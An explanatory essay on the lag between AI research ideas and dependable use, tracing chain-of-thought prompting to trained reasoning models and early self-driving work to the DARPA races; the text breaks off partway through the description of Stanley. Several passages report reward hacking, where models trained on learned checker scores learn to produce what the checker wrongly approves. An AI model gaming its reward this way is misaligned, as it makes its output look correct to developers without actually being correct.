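# How long AI techniques take to go from research idea to dependable use

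## The steps from a research idea to dependable use

An artificial intelligence (AI) technique can work in a research paper or a public trial years before anyone can rely on it. The length of this delay matters to people who have to plan, such as a hospital buying software or a regulator drafting rules. Nobody can look up the delay for a new technique, but older techniques have completed some or all of the steps to dependable use, and we can measure how long each step took.

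Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that putting eight worked examples before the question gave a large Google model the best accuracy then known on a standard set of maths word problems. Developers later trained models, now called reasoning models, to work through problems at length without this prompting.

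The other case is the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert contest for driverless vehicles that a US military research agency held in 2004 and 2005. The best entrant in 2004 covered a little over seven miles of a route of about 150 miles, but five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year. Companies such as Waymo now sell driverless taxi rides to the public.

### Some basic terms

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. The text a user gives it is called the prompt, which may include a question, instructions or a few worked examples, and affects only the conversation it appears in. Developers train the model beforehand by running it over a vast body of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. These adjustments stay in the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

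In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system, to take a series of actions towards a goal rather than only reply as a plain chatbot does.

A system's failure rate is the number of failures per task, mile or hour. Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. (A success rate *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99.5% is about 2.3.) Someone who gives a system ten tasks a day will see roughly one failure a day at one nine, one every ten days at two nines, and one every three months or so at three.

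The number of nines depends on the unit of measurement. A car that fails on average once in a thousand miles has three nines of reliability per mile (99.9%) but only two per ten-mile trip (about 99%), because each trip contains ten chances to fail. A company that wants to sound good will therefore report the per-mile figure.

### Five events, and the order they come in

At least five events in a technology's development should be dated separately: the idea, the first demonstration, the first product, dependable use and wide diffusion. Many accounts combine some of them. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses a coarser sequence adapted from an older theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the new method or capability, innovation is a product made with it, and diffusion is the product's spread. A reviewer for Jotwell,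 a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and diffusion is law firms adopting the tool in large numbers.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also divides diffusion into two stages. The first is early adoption, when individual users have to learn what the product is good for. The second is adaptation, when organisations, business models and sometimes laws have to change, which often requires many people to act together.

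The table lists the five events beside their stages. The dates on the right are for a hypothetical technology, software that reads doctors' handwritten prescriptions.

| Event | What has to happen | Narayanan and Kapoor's stage | Invented date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone proposes the technique in a form that others could try | Invention | 2000 |
| First demonstration | The technique works at least once, under conditions its makers chose or knew in advance | Invention | 2002 |
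| First product | People outside the project can buy it or use it | Innovation | 2005 |
| Dependable use | Ordinary people use it in ordinary conditions, and failures are rare enough for the purpose | No stage of its own | 2010 |
| Wide diffusion | The working product has spread through the economy | Diffusion (adoption, then adaptation) | 2020 |

The fourth row poses a problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each stage with a measure: benchmarks (standard tests) for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. None of these directly measures how often the technology fails in ordinary use. He lists a "capability-reliability gap" among the reasons why tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. But he treats the gap as something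 that slows the move from model to product, and doesn't give it a date, which anyone asking when they can rely on a technique would need.

The events don't always come in the table's order. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the tools still made plenty of mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to the person who reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. A driverless car has no such reviewer on board, so it has to be reliable before it can be widely used. Use can also help improve the technology. Narayanan argues that AI systems have exhausted what they can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, and he gives the decades that self-driving took as his example. If he is right, slow adoption also slows invention.

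When judging how widely a technology has diffused, it is easy to mistake availability for use. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which are reasoning models, became available to a huge user base more or less at once. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before that change, the technology was widely diffused only in the sense that many people had access to it. Figures for AI in general have the same ambiguity. Narayanan's slides compare a survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI with an estimate that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are old now, but the gap between them is what matters here.

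### How the choice of dates sets the lag

A lag is the time between a stated start event and a stated finish event:

lag = finish date − start date

The hard part is choosing which two events to measure between. Suppose a student proposes the prescription reader in 2000. In 2002 her program correctly reads fifty prescriptions she picked herself. A company starts selling it in 2005, to pharmacies that have a pharmacist check every result. By 2010 the program makes fewer mistakes than the staff do, and pharmacies stop checking routine prescriptions. By 2020 most pharmacies in the country have it.

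How long the technology took depends on which two events are compared. It took 3 years to go from demonstration to product, 8 years from demonstration to dependable use, and 20 years from idea to wide diffusion. The five events in this history make ten possible pairs, with lags ranging from 2 years to 20, so people who agree on every date can still give different answers. Two people who both say "it took five years" may also mean different periods, since that was the time from idea to product and also from product to dependable use.

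Forecasts have the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. The two seem to contradict each other, but both may be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will exist and the second when the economy will change. RAND's scheme places operational deployment, when the capability enters widely used products, between these two stages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also warn against assuming that AI will take as long to spread as past technologies did, since software can reach users almost instantly and a capable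 enough system might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one bottleneck, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

Real events can be hard to date. Robotaxis opened to the public in San Diego and Tampa on different dates depending on what counts as opening. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually letting people in, after tens of thousands had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the day from which anyone there could download the app and hail a ride. Six weeks hardly matter in a history that spans decades, but start dates can differ by much more. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks separates research, hype, deployment at scale and economic change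 as processes with very different speeds. He also recalls a talk in 1987 that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. A history that starts at the DARPA races leaves that car out, and although there can be good reasons to do so, they need to be stated.

When the finish event has not happened yet, only the minimum lag is known. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. The service has many customers, but it is still small compared with all driving. Brooks calls the fleet tiny even compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, where he says Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles. The lag from the desert races to wide diffusion is therefore at least the time that has passed so far.

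### Why "dependable" has no single threshold

Dependable use is the hardest of the five events to put a date on. Engineers formally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that calculating this probability requires someone to specify what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will meet, and the range of conditions to which the figure applies. They argue that none of these is settled for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. It may meet web pages and instructions that its designers didn't anticipate, and the software around it keeps changing.

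How reliable a technique must be depends on the task. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. For a tool that suggests memo titles, a 90% success rate, or one nine, is plenty. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

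Test conditions matter as much. The student in the invented example picked her own fifty prescriptions, and a high score on those is weak evidence of performance on a smudged one at closing time. With language models, the user's wording is another, less obvious condition. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books the right flight for a customer who asks to leave on "Friday morning" and the wrong one for a customer who writes "Friday AM". They tested 15 models with rewordings of the same instructions and found that sensitivity to phrasing varied a good deal between models. A success rate measured on one set of phrasings may not hold for the phrasings the public uses.

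The severity of errors also matters. Two agents that manage files might each succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes documents for good. Rabanser and colleagues measure this risk by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, with a low-severity breach weighted at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1. This is a sensible start, but an agent that commits minor breaches in 10% of tasks scores the same as one that does serious damage in 2.5% of them (0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 × 1), and most businesses would much prefer the first agent. Because averages can also hide a rare catastrophe, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

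It also helps if people can predict which tasks a system will fail. If it always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the other 40%, people can send the hard tasks elsewhere. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, they have to check everything.

The date at which a technique becomes dependable also depends on whether a person checks its results. With a pharmacist looking over every result, the prescription reader was arguably dependable when it went on sale in 2005, because the pharmacy as a whole rarely gave out the wrong medicine. Without the pharmacist, it became dependable in 2010. The same program therefore took 3 years to go from demonstration to dependable use if the pharmacist's checking is allowed, and 8 years if it isn't. The same question arises for self-driving cars with a safety driver, a person behind the wheel who can take over at once. A safe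 trip may show that the car is dependable, or only that the car and the driver are dependable together.

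## How chain-of-thought prompting became trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a change in wording that any user could make. More than four years later, a company first released a model that had learned to reason at length without such prompting. Dated papers document most of the steps in between, and several report scores on the same maths problems, so this history is easier to measure than most.

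### Why written steps help

Wei and colleagues illustrate chain-of-thought prompting with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and then buys 6 more. They first showed a language model a solved problem about tennis balls that gave only the final answer, and the model wrongly answered that the cafeteria had 27 apples. They then added the working to the tennis ball example (5 balls plus 2 cans of 3 is 5 + 6 = 11), and the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

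Part of the reason is that these models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work* (2021) that a model does a fixed amount of computation in each pass, however hard the question is. A model that has to give the number of apples straight away must do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass. If it writes "3" first, it can read the 3 back from its own text and do the addition in a new pass.

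The benefit of writing out steps depends on their content and position, not just on the extra computation. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, a large Google model, on a set of grade-school math problems. The model solved about 6% with no steps, and it did no better when it first printed a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, or when it wrote the steps after the answer. Writing the steps before the answer raised the score to 14%.

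A long solution also has more places to go wrong. *NN Inner Monologue*, an online essay about the technique, offers a toy model. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the answer, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability *pⁿ*. For five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives 59% overall, and 99% per step gives 95%. Small models may make so many errors per step that writing out the steps helps them little. The essay also suggests that models may not have shown their working unprompted because they imitate their training text, and people rarely write out their steps.

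### From a game to a benchmark

The first people known to have used chain-of-thought prompting were players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. In July of that year, they and early users of OpenAI's own service found that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if the user set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, enthusiasts discussed this widely and academic groups later rediscovered it more than once. The essay's author helped publicise the technique, so isn't a neutral judge of who came first.

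Researchers needed a standard test to measure how much writing out the working helped. In October 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 20.6% when they trained it on worked solutions and it wrote out its working, but 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. Extending the trend in model size, they estimated that a model trained on worked solutions would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. They called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods.

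Two months later Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". This raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. They also trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size.

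In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences worked as well as formal layouts, and that a large model needed no extra training. The table gives their GSM8K scores, some of which probably come from later revisions of the paper.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
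| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

Small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, writing fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. Anyone who had tried it on a model of ordinary size in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step. Such mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, whereas correct solutions all reach the same one. In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues used this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampling 40 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. A GPT-3 model trained on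 computer code reached 78%, close to the level that the trend in model size had suggested would require a model 57,000 times larger. The method requires generating 40 times as much text per question and works only where answers can be matched and counted.

In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the worked examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised the same model's score to 48.7%, so the one sentence produced most of the gain. It did not improve results on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

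Chain-of-thought prompting was still far from dependable. Its results depended heavily on who wrote the prompt, which made it hard to build into a product. On a task about tracking coin flips, examples written by one member of Wei's team gave 99.6% accuracy, while examples by another gave 71.4%. When the team wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two members couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

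### Training a model on its own solutions

One way round the problem is to train the model so that it writes good steps whatever the prompt. The obstacle was data, because paying people to write out thousands of solutions is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, got the model to write its own. Their procedure, from March 2022, is a loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write steps and an answer for every problem in a training set.
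2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. For each problem it got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint, ask for steps that lead there, and keep those that do, with the hint removed.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, then go back to step 1 with the new model.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" trained GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning the model had written itself. Its score on a test of common-sense questions rose from 36.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 72.5%, about level with a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, its score rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%.

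Zelikman and colleagues noticed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the model's expected reward on a problem is its probability of answering correctly. The standard formula for increasing that expected reward multiplies the adjustment from each attempt by the reward that attempt earned. Wrong attempts therefore have no effect, just as when step 2 discards them. They published the idea of rewarding a model for reasoning that ends in a correct answer, along with its equation, two and a half years before the first reasoning model went on sale.

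### Checking answers and checking steps

Other researchers worked on how to recognise a good solution. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 candidates and the second model picked one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

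The checker sometimes rated wrong solutions highly, a flaw that mattered a good deal later. Accuracy rose as it chose from more candidates, up to about 400, and then began to fall because larger sets were more likely to include such solutions. The checker had also learned from flawed examples, since a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

One response was to judge each line of a model's solutions. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues paid people to do this and trained a checker on their judgements, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes. The checker did about 8% better than one trained on final answers alone, but required considerable labour. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the checker's accuracy as 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K.

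### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Hunter Lightman went on to work on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so the best account is Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The three confirm that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think before it answers. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at maths, and he and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems. After "a bunch of fixes and changes", a model trained with the new method beat all of them.

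Its written reasoning also looked different. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, go back and try another way. Lightman had doubted that he would ever see this from a program that only predicts the next token. Brown recalls long discussions about how to build in such an ability, but it appeared once they let the model think for longer, which they had tried as a baseline. In the toy model above, a single wrong step ruins the answer. A model that catches some of its own mistakes can do better than *pⁿ* and work through much longer solutions.

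In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explained how it was made. The researchers began with a large model that had only learned to predict text. They told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. Maths answers had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. The researchers rewarded correct answers and correct use of the markers, but did not score the reasoning itself.

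For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. The training method scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, for simplicity, only correctness counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. STaR trained the model only on right attempts, while this method also makes wrong ones less likely. But if all 16 attempts fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

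Guo and colleagues tracked how the model R1-Zero performed on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a demanding high-school competition. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The 77.9% comes from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version reported 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls comparable to OpenAI's o1 of September 2024. During training, R1-Zero wrote increasingly long solutions, and its use of the word "wait" rose sharply as it began to reconsider its own work.

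R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, its reasoning was hard to read, and it met all the requirements of only 46.6% of the prompts in an instruction-following test. DeepSeek turned it into R1 through four further stages, and nearly all of this work went into making an existing ability usable. The team trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning again with a reward for sticking to one language, trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and general writing, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that included helpfulness and safety. The first stage cut the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later ones restored it. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, hardly better than R1-Zero, but it met all the requirements of 83.3% of the prompts in the instruction test.

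### Why it did not happen in 2022

By the spring of 2022, the ideas and data needed for trained reasoning had been published. Wei and colleagues had described chain-of-thought prompting, GSM8K supplied thousands of problems whose answers a program could check, and Zelikman and colleagues had connected training on reasoning to reinforcement learning. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to make its models follow instructions. In hindsight, rewarding a model for correct answers looks like the obvious next experiment, which raises the question of why the first product trained this way did not appear until September 2024.

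Weak starting models explain much of the delay. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem early, when GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was too weak to get their training loop started even on simple arithmetic.

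A model's size is a poor guide to whether it can learn to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own results suggested at first that small models couldn't. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after learning from R1's solutions instead. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two models with only 7 billion parameters that other teams trained by reinforcement learning without R1's solutions, and they scored 43.3% and 56.4%. These models were only slightly larger than GPT-J, which could barely do grade-school maths.

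The most likely difference is the models' training data. Guo and colleagues write that their base model was trained on a great deal of maths and code, and so on many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If those answers helped, reasoning was easier to train in 2025 partly because the web contained many worked answers from earlier chatbots, which were not available in 2022.

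The best models of 2022 solved around half of the GSM8K problems with prompting alone, which would have given reinforcement learning plenty of correct solutions to train on. So although the weakness of the models explains why competition maths was out of reach, it doesn't fully explain why no large company was selling a model trained to reason about easier problems a year later.

Long outputs took a lot of computing time, and early models couldn't produce them. The model Nye and colleagues used to run code could handle 1,024 tokens at once and write 512 of them. They had to restrict one test to 212 of its 500 tasks because the working for the rest didn't fit. For Zelikman and colleagues, ten samples took about ten times as long as one, and they capped their GSM8K training to keep it from becoming "prohibitively long". DeepSeek later let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, then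 65,536, and the model's score jumped when the limit went up.

A rich company could probably bear the cost. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. If each had run to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 53 billion, less than 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that the base model had already been trained on. Generating text uses hardware less efficiently than processing existing text, so the share of the cost would be higher. Even so, cost seems to explain the silence of universities better than that of Google or OpenAI.

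Learned checkers were a detour on the way to trained reasoning. A checker that scores each step gives a model much more detailed feedback than a single right or wrong, but a model trained on those scores learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly approves, a failure known as reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of it when their checker only chose among 400 candidates, and training searches far harder, over millions of attempts. DeepSeek tried step checkers early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists the reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, and a learned judge invites reward hacking and needs retraining. *VeriGate* (2026) still counts reward hacking as a problem for models trained directly on such scores.

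The openly published method that worked was cruder than the one many researchers had been refining. It checked the final answer, as STaR had in 2022, so the time spent on the other method can explain some of the delay but not all of it.

The training is also sensitive to its settings. Guo and colleagues describe one that limits how much a single update can change the model. Too low a value wastes much of the training signal, and too high a value can make training unstable. In the last stage, they had to lower the randomness setting because the model was producing incoherent text. When a run fails, the team can't easily tell whether the cause is a bad idea, a bug or a badly chosen setting.

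Other groups had trouble even after DeepSeek published its recipe. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models that researchers had taken from DeepSeek and trained further by reinforcement learning. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. Only one of the models showed solid gains across the tests. These models had already learned from R1's solutions, which may have left less to gain. Still, the result fits what the o1 team says about its own work. Brown says years of research went into o1 and much of it didn't work. Lightman adds that newcomers from universities are often surprised by how many of the problems are engineering.

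The remaining explanation is inattention. Brown remembers reinforcement learning as the fashionable subject from about 2015 to 2019, after its successes at video games and the board game Go. GPT-3 then achieved so much without it that many researchers lost faith in it and moved to other work. By his account, OpenAI's leaders kept funding research on reasoning through the early setbacks. This account comes from the people who succeeded, was given just after the release, and flatters them. The explanation is also weak because it requires several wealthy laboratories to have all overlooked a published idea.

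The evidence best supports weak starting models and slow engineering as joint causes of the delay. Each has support from more than one group, and each would have held back every laboratory at once. Greater attention to the problem may explain why OpenAI got there first. Running DeepSeek's recipe on a large model from 2022 would test the two causes directly. If the model learned to reason well, the delay was mostly due to a lack of effort and know-how, and if it didn't, the field had needed better models.

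### How long it took

The table gives the lag for several pairs of dates. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 project that trained a model from scratch to write its steps in words, so the starting date could be even earlier than July 2020.

| Start event | Finish event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to write steps (2017) | o1 released (September 2024) | About 7 years |
| AI Dungeon players' discovery (July 2020) | o1 released | 4 years 2 months |
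| Wei and colleagues' paper (January 2022) | o1 released | 2 years 8 months |
| STaR (March 2022) | o1 released | 2 years 6 months |
| Wei and colleagues' paper | DeepSeek-R1 released, with its method (January 2025) | 3 years |
| Wei and colleagues' paper | GPT-5 chooses when to reason (August 2025) | 3 years 7 months |
| AI Dungeon players' discovery | GPT-5 chooses when to reason | 5 years 1 month |

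It took 2 years and 8 months to go from a measured demonstration to a first product. Counting from July 2020 gives a better idea of how long a useful trick can be publicly known without being developed. The trick already worked then, and people talked about it, but eighteen months passed before anyone published a systematic test of it on a range of large models. The players' discovery was both an idea and a demonstration, which is common in software because trying something can take no longer than thinking of it.

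After OpenAI released o1, chatbot users had to select the model themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that very few did. The best date for reasoning as a default in a widely used product is therefore August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, although the software still answered many questions without long reasoning.

### What remained unreliable

None of these finish dates marks dependable use. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so about one answer in five was wrong. That is about 0.7 nines, up from less than 0.1 for the base model. On a set of 500 easier competition problems, R1 scored 97.3%, or about 1.6 nines. That might satisfy a student checking homework, but an engineer who needed every calculation to be right would still have to check them all.

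R1 was also still sensitive to the wording of prompts. Guo and colleagues found that including worked examples, the original form of the technique, consistently made R1 perform worse, and they advise users to just describe the problem instead. R1 could also switch to English when the user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese, and it sometimes reasoned at great length about simple questions.

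The gains came mostly on tasks where a program could check the answer quickly. On short factual questions, where thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, R1 got 30.1% right. It improved little on DeepSeek's earlier model at software engineering, because the tests take so long to run that the team had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The team also had no reliable way to score writing. They used a learned judge of helpfulness for only the last 400 steps of training, since longer use led to reward hacking. Lightman, of the o1 team, likewise said that o1 was already better than he was at maths but not as good a software engineer, and that it was "absolutely not better at everything".

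## From the DARPA Grand Challenge to driverless taxis

A driverless car's mistake can kill someone, and nobody is in the driving seat to catch it, whereas a reasoning model's wrong answer may only mean some extra checking for its user. By almost any choice of dates, driverless cars took much longer to become a product than trained reasoning did. Their history is also harder to date, because impressive demonstrations began in the 1980s.

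### Cars that steered themselves before the races

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computer control of its steering, brakes and speed. According to InsideEVs, the van first drove itself in 1986. A year later it drove itself for more than 12 miles on a closed stretch of autobahn and reached its top speed of 60 mph.

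Computers of the time were too slow to examine every part of every image. In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns describes how his group's program kept a running model of the road and the vehicle's motion, and used it to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next image. The program searched only there, then used any difference between the prediction and the image to correct the model. Dickmanns estimates that this made it ten to a hundred times more efficient.

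His group chose to start with freeways in 1985 because they are the most orderly roads, with no crossings and with strict rules on lane width and curvature. In 1997 he still judged city traffic too complex for autonomous driving with the computers available.

Dickmanns's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites* recounts that in October 1994 his group demonstrated autonomous freeway driving near Paris, in public three-lane traffic, at up to 130 km/h and with a guest on board. In November 1995 his car VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports that the car controlled its steering and speed for more than 1,600 km (about 1,000 miles). Its longest stretch without interruption was about 160 km, and its top speed was 180 km/h. The car had no rear-facing camera, so a safety driver triggered each of the 400 or so lane changes. He also watched for distant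 obstacles at the highest speeds.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had its own line of vehicles, called Navlab. In July 1995, two of its researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, took a minivan named Navlab 5 from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It drove 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%) autonomously, according to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015). The team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000.

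That percentage covers steering only. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The program found the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts and discoloured tarmac. The university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) says the researchers had to take the wheel because of newly paved roads with no markings, a low sun, and shadows.

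Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University also reports, a car from the parts supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip of about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. The share of miles had risen from 98.2% to 99% in two decades, though this comparison is unfair to the later car if, as seems likely, it also controlled its own speed. The share of miles is also a poor guide to how close a car is to being a product. If a car needs a person for 1% of a long journey and nobody can predict which 1%, the person has to sit there the whole way.

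DARPA, the US military research agency, had also tried autonomous driving before. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes its Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine that the agency began funding in 1984. In cross-country trials from August 1987, it reached 5 km/h and completed about 75% of its test runs. DARPA cancelled the funding in 1988 and did not make another large attempt until the races.

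### Three races

In 2003, DARPA announced the Grand Challenge, a prize competition for vehicles racing with nobody aboard and no human help. The 2004 and 2005 events took place in the Mojave desert and had a ten-hour limit. The 2007 event, the Urban Challenge, took place in a mock city.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of mock city streets |
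| Entrants | 107 teams registered, 15 raced | 195 teams registered, 23 raced | 11 robots in the final |
| Finishers | None | Five, four of them within the limit | Six |
| Best result | 7.3 miles | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 53 min 58 s | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), about 4 h 10 min |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

*Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* (Thrun, 2006) gives the 7.3-mile figure for 2004. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team, whose car, Stanley, won the next race only 18 months later. Stanley averaged 19.1 mph and, according to InternetNews' *Stanford's Stanley Wins Off-Road Prize* (2005), finished almost 11 minutes ahead of a Carnegie Mellon Humvee.

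### How Stanley found the road

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders and a camera on its roof, and six computers in the boot. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) gives a full account of how it worked. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 coordinates that marked out the course, with the corridor width and speed limit for each part. Since the route was already set, the car's task was to find drivable ground inside a corridor 3 to 30 metres wide, fast enough to finish in ten hours.

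The lasers pointed forward and down at slightly different angles, and each sweep measured the distance to 181 points on the ground ahead. The software placed these points on a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount. It marked other squares with readings as drivable and left squares with no readings as unknown.

The car nearly drove off the road because of this rule. To turn a distance into a height, the software needed to know how the car was tilted, and on rough ground its estimate was always slightly wrong. An error of half a degree changes the calculated height of a point 30 metres away by about 26 cm (30 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26). The height limit was 15 cm, so an error that size was enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle. In the team's test data, the rule wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacles.

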